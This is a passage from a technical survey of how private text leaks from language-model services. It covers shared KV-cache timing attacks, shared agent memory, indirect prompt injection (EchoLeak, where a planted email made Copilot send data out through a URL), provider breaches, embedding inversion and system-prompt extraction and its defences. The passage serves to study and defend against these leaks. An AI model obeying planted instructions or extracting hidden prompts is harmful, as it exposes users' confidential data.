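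Pr(y | c(d); θ(d)) = Pr(y | c(d′); θ(d′))

and the reply contains no information about d. This has to hold for every query the stranger could send, including queries that start a search or a tool call. It also covers only the words of the reply. The time the reply takes and the logs on somebody's server are outside the equation, and both have exposed users' text.

The condition helps to locate the fault after a leak. If the assistant quotes one patient's note to another patient, the model has copied from its context as it normally does, and the fault is in the search that fetched the note. Training the model to refuse more often would not fix the search. It is fairer to blame the model when it disobeys its instructions by disclosing text that belonged in the context, such as a doctor's private remark about the patient who is asking.

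### Leaks that needed no question

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users found the titles of strangers' conversations in their chat history. OpenAI took the service offline and traced the fault to an open-source library rather than the language model. Its servers used the library to read user data from a shared store, and if someone cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the connection could deliver that person's data to the next user. The bug may also have shown strangers the first message of a new conversation and exposed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window.

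Some applications expose their stored data directly. In January 2026, AppleInsider's *Highly insecure AI apps in the App Store are leaking* described Firehound, research group CovertLabs' public list of apps with exposed databases and files. The list then contained 198 iPhone apps, and AppleInsider estimated that millions of users were affected.

An application with access controls can still lose track of which user is asking between login and search. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of security in systems that connect models to tools, recommends that every request carry a token identifying the tenant, and that the model, the search and the cache each check it before returning any data. If any one of them skips the check, two customers' records can be mixed.

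### Shared caches and response times

Before writing a reply, a model computes a key and a value for each token in its context. These are lists of numbers that it uses when processing later tokens. They depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two requests with the same opening produce the same keys and values until they diverge. Servers therefore store them in a KV cache and reuse them, which lets the reply to a request with a cached opening start sooner. If all customers share one cache, a fast reply can mean that somebody else recently sent a request with the same opening.

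*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains how the server finds a match. It divides the text into blocks of B tokens and computes a short code for each with a hash function H:

h₀ = H(block 0),  hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, block j)

Because each code includes the previous one, two requests match from the first token up to the last complete block they share. The formula does not include the customer's identity. A provider can separate customers by adding a secret value for each one to the first hash, which also changes all the later codes.

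Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 commercial services for such sharing in September and October 2024 (*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, 2025). They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account, then sent a prompt with the same first 95% from another account and timed the reply. For comparison, they timed replies to prompts that nobody had sent before. They collected 250 timings of each kind and reported caching only if a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 100 million tests. The maximum cost of a test on the chat services ranged from $1.69 to $8.44.

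They detected caching at eight providers, and seven of these shared a cache among all customers. Average precision in the table measures how well the response times separated cached from uncached prompts. With equal numbers of both, guessing would score about 0.5 and perfect separation would score 1.

| Provider and model | Widest sharing detected | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Replicate, Llama 3 8B | All customers | 1.00 |
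| Perplexity, Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 0.90 |
| Deep Infra, Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 0.84 |
| Azure, embedding model | All customers | 0.80 |
| OpenAI, embedding model | All customers | 0.78–0.79 |
| Fireworks, Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 0.77–0.79 |
| Lepton, Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 0.70–0.71 |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o mini | Same organization | 0.79–0.86 |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 Haiku | Same organization | 0.84 |

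Gu and colleagues informed the providers in October 2024 and waited more than 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending the sharing between organizations or correcting their documentation, and OpenAI fixed its embedding service. The table therefore shows what these companies did in 2024, not necessarily what they do now. Such an audit can also miss caching. DeepSeek cached prompts separately for each user and said so in its replies, but the audit found no difference in its response times.

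An attacker can use timing to test whether a specific text they already have in mind is in the cache. The audit used equal numbers of cached and uncached prompts, which made the task easier than it is in practice, where most guesses are wrong. Suppose one guess in 1,000 is really in the cache, and the attacker detects half of the true cases with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, which is about the lowest rate that 250 samples can measure. Only one alarm in nine would then be correct. Accuracy was stable for prompts above roughly 1,000 tokens but fell towards chance as prompts got shorter.

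Recovering an unknown prompt requires many such questions in a row. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, NDSS 2025) presents PromptPeek, which, according to *Systematization of Knowledge*, uses a shared KV cache to reconstruct another user's prompt one token at a time. Gu and colleagues considered the same approach for the commercial services but could not make it work, because they could not reliably detect a single additional cached token, and one wrong token ruins the rest of the reconstruction. Repeating a measurement doesn't help much, since the attacker's own first attempt puts the guessed text in the cache.

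Gu and colleagues were also sceptical of an earlier demonstration by Song and colleagues. It ran on a local machine with no network delay, relied on knowledge of what the prompts were like, and cleared the cache between measurements, yet still needed more than 200 measurements per token. At that rate, a system prompt of 97 tokens, the average in the Poe tests, would take more than 19,000 measurements. Gu and colleagues don't rule out a practical attack, which they think would be easier where the text follows a known form with a few private details filled in. A clinic's intake questionnaire fits that description.

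Researchers disagree about how much separate caches reduce performance. Gu and colleagues expected little loss, because two users seldom send the same long opening. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) reports more overlap. In a collection of ChatGPT conversations, the reuse rate was 25% between users and 7% within one user's requests. In a collection of task prompts, the corresponding rates were 63% and zero. Separate caches lengthened the wait for the first token by 2.3% to 8.9% on a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters and by 8.3% to 38.9% on one with 70 billion. The paper proposes sharing only the entries that a classifier labels harmless, which slows responses less than separate caches but makes each user's privacy depend on the classifier's accuracy.

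Another option is to keep one cache and hide its effects, for example by delaying the fast replies. *Where the Savings Go* (2026) examines the limits of this approach. The server does less work when a prompt's opening is cached, and an attacker can look for this difference by counting the server's processing steps, which queueing delays don't affect. The method needs a short interval when no other tenant's request arrives.

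The same paper points out that separation by tenant does not separate users who share an account. All the clinic's patients reach the model through the clinic's one account with its model provider, so they count as one customer in the provider's cache. To separate its patients from each other there, the clinic has to find out whether the provider lets it mark requests by patient.

### Memory that an agent's users share

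Some agents save each completed task and look up similar ones when a new task arrives, so that the model can follow a solution that worked before. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) studies what happens when the saved tasks come from other people. Each record is a pair (qᵢ, sᵢ) of a past user's question and the agent's solution. For a new query q, the agent fetches a set of similar records E(q, M) from its memory M and gives the model

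C ⊕ E(q, M) ⊕ q

where C is the system prompt and ⊕ joins texts, as before. Questions from earlier users are now in a stranger's context. One of the paper's examples is an agent that answers staff questions about health records. The questions alone could reveal which patient someone was asking about and why.

The attacker in this study has black-box access and tries to obtain as many past questions as possible. The paper considers one attacker who knows only the agent's field and task, and another who has also learned some details of its design by using it. Each query can expose only the few records that the agent fetches for it, as with a document store, so both attackers have to vary their queries to collect more.

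The attack depends on users sharing one memory, which the operator can change. If each user has a separate memory, E(q, M) contains only the asker's own records, so even the most successful query returns only what that person already knew. The drawback is that the agent has fewer examples to learn from. An operator who wants to keep a shared memory could remove personal details from solutions before saving them, but would have to trust that the removal caught everything.

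### Planted instructions

Separate memories and permission checks stop a stranger from reading a user's data through the stranger's own account. They do not prevent indirect prompt injection, in which text planted by a stranger causes the user's own assistant to send the data out. The assistant is acting for its legitimate user, so it has permission to read everything it fetches.

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is the best-documented case. The security company Aim Security found it in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a user's mail and documents, and disclosed it in June 2025. An outsider sent the victim an ordinary-looking email. When the victim later asked Copilot about a related subject, the search could place the email in the context beside the victim's confidential files. Instructions in the email then caused Copilot to include some of that material in a web address. The victim's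 software loaded the address automatically, which sent the data to the attacker's server. The victim did not have to click anything or even open the email. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers and said it had affected no customers.

In January 2026 another company, Miggo Security, reported a similar weakness in Google's Gemini assistant. The attacker planted text in the description of a calendar invitation. If the victim then asked Gemini about the day's appointments, Gemini could write a summary of private meetings into a new calendar event, which in many workplaces the attacker could read. Google confirmed the weakness and fixed it. Researchers demonstrated both flaws and reported them to the companies, so the two cases show that this kind of attack worked in widely used products but are little evidence of how often criminals have used it.

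Copilot and Gemini read only what their users could read, so neither case involved a failure to separate accounts. The data escaped because the assistant had private text and a stranger's text in the same context, and some way of sending information out. Automated search can make the planted instructions more persuasive. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) uses a black-box search to find instructions that make an agent with long-term memory retrieve its user's private records and pass them to a tool the attacker controls. The search scores each attempt by the share of records obtained. Such an attack could succeed even if only the user had access to the agent's memory.

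### Breaches at the companies that run the models

Many applications send their requests to an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own servers, often through a reseller or router. Every company on that path can read the whole context. The security company Dragos studied this path in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), which Ars Technica covered in its November 2026 report *A leaky AI supply chain is exposing secret user data at an alarming rate*.

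From July to November, the Dragos team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services, each containing unique web links and keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts. If anyone used a key, the team could tell which prompt it came from. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that attackers were stealing data from three hosting companies, none of which knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. These requests contained a couple of hundred keys, and the attackers tried some of the keys within hours. The same servers were processing real customers' requests, and Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers copied those too.

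The leak came from the infrastructure rather than the models. The attackers could read the requests on the server in plain text, so they did not need to query a model.

Users' prompts have also been exposed without a break-in. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), Dragos found that resellers on one marketplace could record customers' prompts just by switching on logging. It also found that a Chinese AI laboratory's systems had opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two thirds of those marked for no data collection or "zero data retention", a promise not to store requests after processing them.

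An opened link is weaker evidence of a breach than the use of a key. The Chinese developer MiniMax said on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted and stored links from some requests and automatically visited some of them, and that it had found no sign of prompts reaching third parties. But Dragos's results would miss a thief who copied a prompt and ignored the key in it, so three breaches is a minimum.

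OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, dropped three of them and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (a provider's access points for particular models). OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) explains that some of those removals were precautionary and that the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. It links to notices from three providers, including Together AI's *Security event* (2026), which tells customers that some of their prompts from June and July had leaked. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, attributes the leak to an AI coding agent that put an access key into public code, which opened a private collection of customers' prompts that Together AI had kept for testing.

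Two more providers disclosed incidents in the same month. An intruder used a flaw in SGLang, a widely used program for running models, to get into a server at NEAR AI. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the intruder took the chat history, settings and logs of 18 agents and the account details of about 100 users, and could have watched live requests on 8 November, even those in the service's confidential mode. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* that a breach at Fireworks AI exposed the chats of some Notion AI users, who would have had little reason to think about Fireworks.

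For the clinic, the column of who may see each item now also includes the provider and any router, because a patient's note in the context for a request is also on their servers. The clinic can send notes through fewer companies by buying directly from the one that runs the model. It can also plant its own unused keys to detect a theft, but neither measure protects a note that the provider has already lost.

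### Whether wording alone has crossed between users

None of these attacks and incidents used an optimized input from the attacker's own account to make a model output text from another user whose context was properly isolated. The attack on agent memory required users to share a memory. PromptPeek required a shared cache and relied on the server's behaviour rather than the content of the model's output. EchoLeak required the victim's assistant to read the attacker's email. The incidents at the inference providers involved stolen files and requests.

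There is therefore almost no public evidence of such a crossing, and the equation at the start gives a reason to expect none in the words of a reply. However, companies don't publish every incident, and a user who sees what looks like a stranger's medical history can't easily tell whether it is real, since models invent convincing ones.

An application may not separate its users' data properly. A query can't retrieve data that the application would never fetch for that user, but it can reveal that the application fetches more than its designers intended. Suppose a clinic's booking tool takes a patient number from the model and returns that patient's appointments. Unless the tool checks the number against the login, anyone who can influence what the model writes can change the number and get another patient's appointments, even though the accounts look separate.

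## Stored embeddings and fine-tuning data compared with prompts

A clinic that checks every login correctly can still leak private text stored outside the context. Someone might steal its embedding database, and any user might extract text from past chats by querying the model that the clinic fine-tuned on them.

### How vec2text turns a vector back into text

Inversion matters when a database contains only vectors, because a thief can simply read any passages stored beside them. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes hosted search services that work with vectors alone. The data owner sends the service only embeddings, gets back the index numbers of the nearest ones, and looks up the text on its own machines. The owner could easily conclude that the service holds no private text.

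Suppose an embedding model φ has turned a text x into the vector e. Inverting e means finding the text whose own embedding comes closest to it:

x̂ = argmaxₓ cos(φ(x), e)

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. There are too many possible texts to try them all, so the researchers trained two language models, an inverter and a corrector, to do the search. They call this method vec2text. The inverter learns from millions of texts and their vectors to guess a text from e alone. The program then embeds the guess. The corrector receives e, the guess, the guess's vector and the difference between the two vectors, and writes a better version. The program embeds that version, and the cycle repeats.

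In one example, the hidden sentence was about the German artist Nabo Gass, born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The first guess had the right name but gave his birth date and place as 11 August 1974 in Erlangen. The second guess had the right year, the third was correct except for a comma, and the fourth matched exactly.

Most of the attack's accuracy comes from comparing vectors. After 50 rounds, a corrector that was given the vector of each guess had recovered 52.0% of texts exactly, compared with 4.2% for one that was not. An attacker therefore must be able to run the embedding model, which anyone with an account can do for most commercial ones.

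In the best-known result from 2023, vec2text exactly recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages from their embeddings by GTR-base, an openly available model. It used 50 rounds of correction, with several candidates in each. For OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, the rate was 60.9% at about 32 tokens and 8.0% for texts averaging 81 tokens. Having more tokens to get right would explain only part of this drop. If each token had the same independent chance of being right in both cases, 60.9% at 32 tokens would imply about 28% at 81. The rest of the drop may occur because a vector of the same size has to represent more text.

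Exact match understates the harm to a clinic, because a recovered note can get a medical term wrong and still reveal who was in intensive care. On clinical notes cut to 32 tokens, vec2text recovered only 26% exactly but got 89% of the patients' full names right. The names were fake, because the original collection had none.

In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments with the released inverters. They obtained 94% on GTR-base and 8.1% on the longer OpenAI texts, very close to the original figures. But the inverter for longer texts recovered only 4.8% of the 32-token texts, for which the original team had used a separate, unreleased model. Inverters therefore work much better on texts of about the length they were trained on.

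The OpenAI inverter recovered 36% of the easy passwords from a 2015 leak, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones, while the GTR-base inverter recovered none. An embedding can therefore preserve a string that has little or no meaning, so a password pasted into a policy document may be recoverable from the document's embedding.

### The test of current commercial embeddings

In November 2026, Elaasar and Lopes published a test of two newer commercial models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, with GTR-base for comparison. They trained a separate vec2text inverter and corrector for each. The test had five categories of 800 texts, each 60 to 80 characters long, about one short sentence.

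| Category | OpenAI, exact match | Mistral, exact match | GTR-base, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrases of the general instructions | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The matching rule ignored capitalization and stripped white space. BERTScore, a measure of closeness in meaning, was above 87 out of 100 for every category except code, so many of the failed reconstructions were probably close to the original.

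These rates are not evidence that embeddings have become safer since 2023. GTR-base, which gave the 92% result, scored 9.0% here on Wikipedia passages. Elaasar and Lopes allowed at most five rounds of correction, with one candidate at a time, and trained on web passages instead of Wikipedia. Those choices probably matter far more than any change in the embeddings. Someone who has stolen a database can also run as many rounds as they like.

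The health-related texts are requests from a public collection that contain words like "symptom" or "hospital", not patient records. Many may share an opening such as "What are the symptoms of", which an inverter can guess without using much information from the vector. Elaasar and Lopes did not test the inverter without the right vector, so they can't say how much of the 47.4% came from guessing. They also did not measure how often the inverter recovered names, numbers or diagnoses, which the clinic would most want to know.

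The 47.4% comes from a sample of 800 texts, so it has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points either way, much less than the gap between OpenAI and Mistral. But each result comes from a single training run, and another run or another attack might rank the embedding models differently. This table alone is therefore not a good reason to switch from OpenAI to Mistral to protect patients.

Training took about 61 hours on five data-centre GPUs for each commercial model. That is a real expense for a curious individual, but a small one for an attacker who has already put in the effort to steal a database.

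### Noise and the attacks that allow for it

An operator can add random noise to each vector before storing it. If z is the clean vector, the stored one is

y = z + ε,  ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

where σ sets the typical size of the noise in each number. Morris and colleagues tested this in 2023. At σ = 0.01, search quality fell by about 2%, while vec2text's score for shared phrases (BLEU) fell to 13% of its original value. At σ = 0.1, search practically stopped working. The result made a little noise look like an excellent bargain, but the researchers pointed out that they had trained their inverter on clean vectors and that one trained with noise might do better.

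Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, studied such an attacker in August 2026. They first explain why simply training vec2text on noisy vectors gains little. The corrector compares the stolen vector with the vector of its guess, but the embedding service adds fresh noise to the guess as well:

y − y′ = (z − z′) + (ε − ε′)

The noise in the second bracket has twice the variance of the noise in either vector. As the guess improves, the useful difference z − z′ shrinks but the noise does not, so the corrector increasingly responds to noise.

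Their method, DAEI, passes both vectors through a denoiser h before comparing them. Training a denoiser normally requires clean vectors, which this attacker never sees. For Gaussian noise, however, a known statistical result called Stein's unbiased risk estimate gives the expected error without them:

E‖h(y) − z‖² = E[‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ² div h(y)] − dσ²

Here d is the number of entries in the vector, and div h(y) measures how strongly the denoiser's output reacts to small changes in its input. The clean vector z does not appear on the right-hand side, so the attacker can minimize the error using only noisy vectors.

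| Embedding model | vec2text trained on noisy vectors, BLEU | DAEI on noisy vectors, BLEU | vec2text on clean vectors, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 19.2 | 48.8 | 62.5 |
| GTE-base | 12.5 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

DAEI reached 70% to 80% of the score that vec2text reaches without noise. A version trained for σ = 0.01 still scored 39.7 on GTR-base when the noise was twice as large. It scored 48.7 on medical exam questions, which were not in its training data.

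The attacker in this study can send texts to the same noisy embedding service and knows that the noise is Gaussian. Sending one text repeatedly is enough to estimate the noise's size. Wang and colleagues tested only two open embedding models, with texts of up to 32 tokens, and did not report exact matches. Their results don't give a recovery rate for a commercial product, but they undermine the claim that a little noise makes stolen vectors harmless. Operators can't just add much more noise, because search fails long before σ is large. Noise levels chosen by this kind of testing also have no formal guarantee, unlike noise calibrated for differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one record can change the output.

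Seputis and colleagues suggest the simpler defence of rounding each number in the vector to 8 bits. On a collection of written arguments, vec2text's BLEU fell from 59.1 to 19.0 while search quality did not change. On short questions from Quora, it fell only from 35.9 to 27.3. They used inverters not trained on rounded vectors, so this result has the same weakness as the 2023 noise test. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) describes another defence, which multiplies all vectors by a number known only to the user. This leaves the order of the search results unchanged and is meant to disrupt the inverter.

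### What newer attacks need

Vec2text needs a large set of texts with their vectors and many queries to the embedding model. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) compares several later methods that need less. ZSInvert requires no training and, like Zero2Text, needs only queries to the embedding model. TEIA makes no queries but trains a stand-in for the embedding model on a small leaked set of texts with their vectors. Every method in the comparison needs either access to the embedding model or some leaked data from it.

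Methods that need less also tend to recover less. On one collection with OpenAI embeddings, TEIA's overlap with the original wording was 22 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, compared with 14 for an older method. In Wang and colleagues' tests on noisy vectors, ZSInvert found texts whose embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.86 to 0.96 with the originals. Reported alone, that similarity would have looked like a serious breach, but the BLEU score for matching wording was only about 1 out of 100.

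Keeping the embedding model's name secret offers limited protection. Raelijohn and colleagues identified the model behind a search system using only the set of documents it returned. They ran the same query through several candidate models and eliminated any that fetched different documents. The method works only if the documents are public and the right model is among the candidates. The clinic's patient leaflets would meet the first condition, but its patient notes would not.

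### What fine-tuning leaves in the weights

Fine-tuning data leaks differently, because the attacker queries the model itself. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) defines a text s as extractable if, for some opening c, Pr(s | c) is high, meaning the model is likely to produce s when given c. A fine-tuned model has memorized s if s is extractable and appears in the fine-tuning data.

Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the text it is trained on, and memorization is more likely when that text is repeated or the dataset is small. A chat that appears 20 times in the data shifts the weights towards its wording 20 times. Developers usually train on a small dataset in several passes, so the model sees each chat repeatedly even if the file contains it once. A small dataset also has fewer other examples to pull the weights elsewhere.

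Distinctive strings are also at risk. A model can learn to produce "Please arrive ten minutes early" from general English without storing anything about one patient, so that sentence in an output is no evidence of memorization. A random ten-digit phone number has a probability of one in ten billion unless the model has stored it. Training can raise that probability only by storing the number, so the correct number in an output is strong evidence of memorization.

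The kinds of text that models recite are consistent with the idea that repetition leads to memorisation. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) examined passages that open models had reproduced from their training data. These passages included software licences, Bible passages, thesis cover pages and formulaic notices from old newspapers, all of which recur widely in almost the same words. The clinic's model would be more likely to recite the standard consent form than one patient's story. But if a patient writes every week about the same complaint, the details are repeated too, and the model could learn them.

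Results for fine-tuned models vary considerably. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) tested models that write code. The attack retrieved 54.9% of a set of extractable texts from StarCoder2-15B's original training data, but only 23.5% after further fine-tuning, so the new training partly overwrote what the model had memorized. The fine-tuning data was easier to extract from smaller models than from larger ones. This is a drawback for an organization like the clinic, which might choose a small model because it is cheap and can run on its own computers.

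The way a developer fine-tunes also matters. LoRA, a widely used method, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. It replaces a weight matrix W with

W + BA

where B and A are thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the inner dimension of B and A is 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million, or 0.4%. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* found models fine-tuned with LoRA highly resistant to extraction, even under a relaxed definition of memorization. This is encouraging for a developer who was going to use LoRA anyway. However, the extraction test starts the model from a single neutral token and collects whatever it writes. Somebody who already knows the first half of a patient's message has a much better opening to try, and resistance to the first kind of attack doesn't settle the second.

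### Production models and alignment data

Chat assistants seldom recite their training data unprompted, so for a while they looked safer than the base models they are built on. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues challenged that impression in a 2023 paper on production models, which they later extended. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) explains one line of that research, in which an experimenter fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public developer service to weaken the training that kept it from reciting. The fine-tuned model then produced pieces of *New York Times* articles.

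Those articles came from the model's earlier training, not its fine-tuning data, so the experiment doesn't measure how readily fine-tuning data leaks. But it does mean that training a model to refuse may leave the memorized text in the weights. Even if the clinic's model refused a thousand requests for past chats, the clinic still wouldn't know whether the weights contain them.

Direct evidence about later training stages comes from open models, whose training data researchers can check. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) looked for alignment data, which they define as examples chosen to steer a model's behaviour or improve particular skills. A developer's choice of such data can account for much of its advantage over competitors. The researchers gave the model only the markers that open a user's turn and let it write the rest. Because these markers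 first appear late in training, the model tends to continue with text like the examples from that stage.

One study generated a million texts from OLMo 2 13B and compared them with the 939,000 examples from one stage of the model's training. It found almost no memorization by matching characters, but a conservative estimate using semantic similarity, with a threshold of 0.95, was at least ten times higher. In one case, the model reproduced an arithmetic question and its worked answer but changed all four wrong answer choices. The character-matching score was 0.70, below the usual threshold of 0.9, although the question was recognizably the same.

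A near copy is as good as the original for a competitor who wants training material. Barbero and colleagues trained a smaller OLMo model on about 930,000 extracted examples. It scored 78% on a test of school mathematics, compared with 74% for the model trained on the real data. It did worse on harder mathematics (17% against 21%) and much worse at following precise instructions (50% against 66%).

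Semantic similarity is a less suitable measure for the clinic. A generated chat about a man with back pain may closely resemble a real one without revealing anything about the real man. Some similarity is also inevitable with 939,000 examples to compare against. When the researchers gave the model a single neutral token instead of the chat markers, the average best similarity was 0.857, down from 0.892 with the markers.

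The same study found verbatim copies in a model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and does not directly train the model to reproduce the questions. Training still made some questions about a million times more probable, and the researchers could not explain why. Examples that appeared in many versions or resembled text from earlier training seemed more likely to be memorized. The method requires control over the markers, which commercial services do not normally give users, so it does not directly apply to a closed model.

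### The document that Claude Opus 4.5 recited

In late 2025, a closed model reproduced a long training document. *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) recounts that Richard Weiss was extracting the system prompt of Anthropic's newly released Claude Opus 4.5 when its output mentioned a section called "soul_overview". He asked for that section and received a document of about 14,000 tokens on Claude's character and values. Weiss generated it ten times, and the only difference was one missing parenthesis. Reddit users obtained passages with identical wording, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model’s ‘Soul’*.

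That consistency was good evidence, and Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, confirmed that the text was based on a real document. She said Anthropic had trained Claude on it, including by supervised learning, in which the model learns from example texts. She also said the extracted versions were not always completely accurate, but most were "pretty faithful to the underlying document".

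Nobody outside Anthropic can easily quantify how accurate a "pretty faithful" extraction is. Anthropic published a full version on 21 January 2026, but by then it had grown to more than 35,000 tokens (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*). Both texts begin by saying that Anthropic trains Claude, but the published version describes the company's mission in different words (Anthropic, 2026, *Claude's Constitution*). A mismatch between the two texts could therefore be an error by the model or a revision by Anthropic.

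The document was not in the system prompt, so an operator who listed hidden text only from recorded requests would have missed it. The case shows that a model available only through a company's service can reproduce thousands of words from its training. It is weaker evidence that a model could reproduce a single customer's chat, because a text meant to shape a model's whole character was probably much more prominent in training than one conversation among thousands. Askell did not say how often the document had appeared. Anthropic could also respond by publishing the document, which the clinic can't do with its patients' chats.

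### Four kinds of hidden text

The table puts these results beside the earlier ones for prompts and documents.

| Hidden text | Access needed | What an attacker recovers | Strongest relevant figure | Can the operator undo the exposure? | Formal guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Ordinary chat | Often the wording, sometimes only the function | 88.7% of 1,200 public applications leaked (Yang and colleagues) | Partly: the operator can revoke keys and rewrite rules, but can't recall the old wording | None once the text is in the context |
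| Retrieved documents | Ordinary chat, usually with many queries | Passages or paraphrases of them | Up to 96.9% of an undefended store (Coşğun and colleagues) | Partly: deleting a document and its index entries stops further leaks | Only for documents that a correct access check keeps out of the context |
| Embeddings | A copy of the vectors, plus use of the embedding model or some leaked data from it | Short texts, sometimes exactly; the gist of longer ones | 92% of 32-token texts in 2023 (Morris and colleagues); 47.4% of short health-related requests in 2026 (Elaasar and Lopes) | No: the thief keeps the copy | Only with noise calibrated for differential privacy |
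| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary queries; for some methods, the model's weights | Some examples, mostly repeated ones, verbatim or nearly so | One document of about 14,000 tokens, mostly faithful (Willison) | Partly: retraining without the example stops further leaks, but not from copies of the old weights | Only with differentially private training |

The percentages in these rows are not directly comparable because they measure different things. The 88.7% is a share of applications, the 96.9% a share of one document store, and the 47.4% a share of separate short sentences. The last row has no rate because nobody knows how many other training documents Claude Opus 4.5 would not recite. The standard of success also differs. Two researchers judged whether a system prompt was real, while a program checked whether an inverted sentence matched the original. Some studies report an average score instead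 of a share of successes. For example, the 0.745 that Nie and colleagues obtained for system prompts on GPT-4o does not mean that 74.5% of the prompts leaked.

The figures also leave out how likely an attacker is to get the necessary access. A rough estimate of the expected harm from each kind of text is

expected harm = Pr(access) × Pr(recovery | access) × harm if recovered

Any customer can question the model, so the first factor, an attacker's chance of access, is close to 1 for a system prompt. If the clinic put the chance of someone stealing its vectors at 1% a year, a recovery rate of 47.4% would mean that each short text had about a 0.5% chance of being exposed in a year. That is far below the 88.7% for the system prompt, but the vectors still deserve more protection if the text is a patient's diagnosis and the system prompt contains only the opening hours.

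## Choosing a defence and what it costs in usefulness

Any customer can question the clinic's assistant, so the clinic can protect its system prompt only by making each question less likely to reveal it. An assistant that refused every question would leak nothing, but it would also be useless. A leakage score is therefore of little use without a measure of how well the assistant still answers honest questions.

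LeakBench, a benchmark that Yang and colleagues published with their measurement of 1,200 applications, tests both how well a defence prevents extraction and how it affects usefulness. It contains 50 system prompts from public collections and 200 adversarial queries for each of three open models. The adversarial queries come from online security communities, earlier research and PLeak's published set. About 5,000 honest queries, roughly 100 for each system prompt, test whether the assistant still does its job.

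A language model grades the replies on three scales from 1 to 10. The leakage score measures how much of the system prompt a reply reveals, so 1 is best. The other two scales measure the quality of honest answers and how well they match those of the same assistant without a defence, and higher is better on both. The results for Llama 3.1 8B show the range of outcomes.

| Defence | Leakage | Response quality | Consistency |
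|---|---|---|---|
| Four published kinds of protective instruction | 5.6–7.1 | 7.1–7.6 | 6.6–7.0 |
| Protective instruction written by GPT-4.1 | 6.1 | 7.6 | 7.3 |
| PromptKeeper (output filter) | 5.9 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| PromptObfuscation (learned vectors) | 1.1 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| SysVec (learned vectors) | 1.1 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| AREA (protective instruction plus learned vectors) | 1.4 | 7.1 | 6.9 |

### Protective instructions

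Any operator can easily add an instruction against disclosure to the system prompt, and honest users hardly notice it. In LeakBench, such instructions left much of the prompt exposed. But the main comparison has no score for an unprotected prompt, so it doesn't show how much the instructions helped.

*PSM* (Jawad and Brunel, 2025) included unprotected prompts. It sent 59 published extraction queries to assistants with 30 application-style prompts, and a language model judged whether each reply contained at least a paraphrase of the prompt.

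| Model | No defence | One-sentence instruction | Optimized suffix (PSM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 42% | 28% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 59% | 51% | 5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 11% | 4% |

The optimized suffix is a protective instruction that comes from an automated search. If p is the system prompt and S the suffix, the search tries to solve

min over S of L(p ⊕ S), subject to U(p ⊕ S) ≥ τ

Here L measures how much of the prompt a set of 50 training attacks recovers, U measures how well the assistant still answers honest questions, and τ is the lowest usefulness the operator will accept. A language model proposes five suffixes, receives the scores of the best ones and proposes five more, for up to ten rounds. The operator needs only ordinary access to the model. The search used none of the 59 test queries.

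On these prompts, the protected assistants kept 99.7% to 101.9% of their original usefulness. But Jawad and Brunel measured usefulness by semantic similarity to reference answers, so an answer that left out one important warning would score only slightly lower.

The leakage rates are also averages over single attempts. Each model was tested with 59 queries on each of 30 prompts, or 1,770 attempts, so a rate of 5% means that about 89 succeeded. Those 89 could all have come from two badly protected prompts, or every prompt could have leaked to about three of the queries. In the second case, an attacker who tried all 59 queries would extract every prompt, since only one query has to work.

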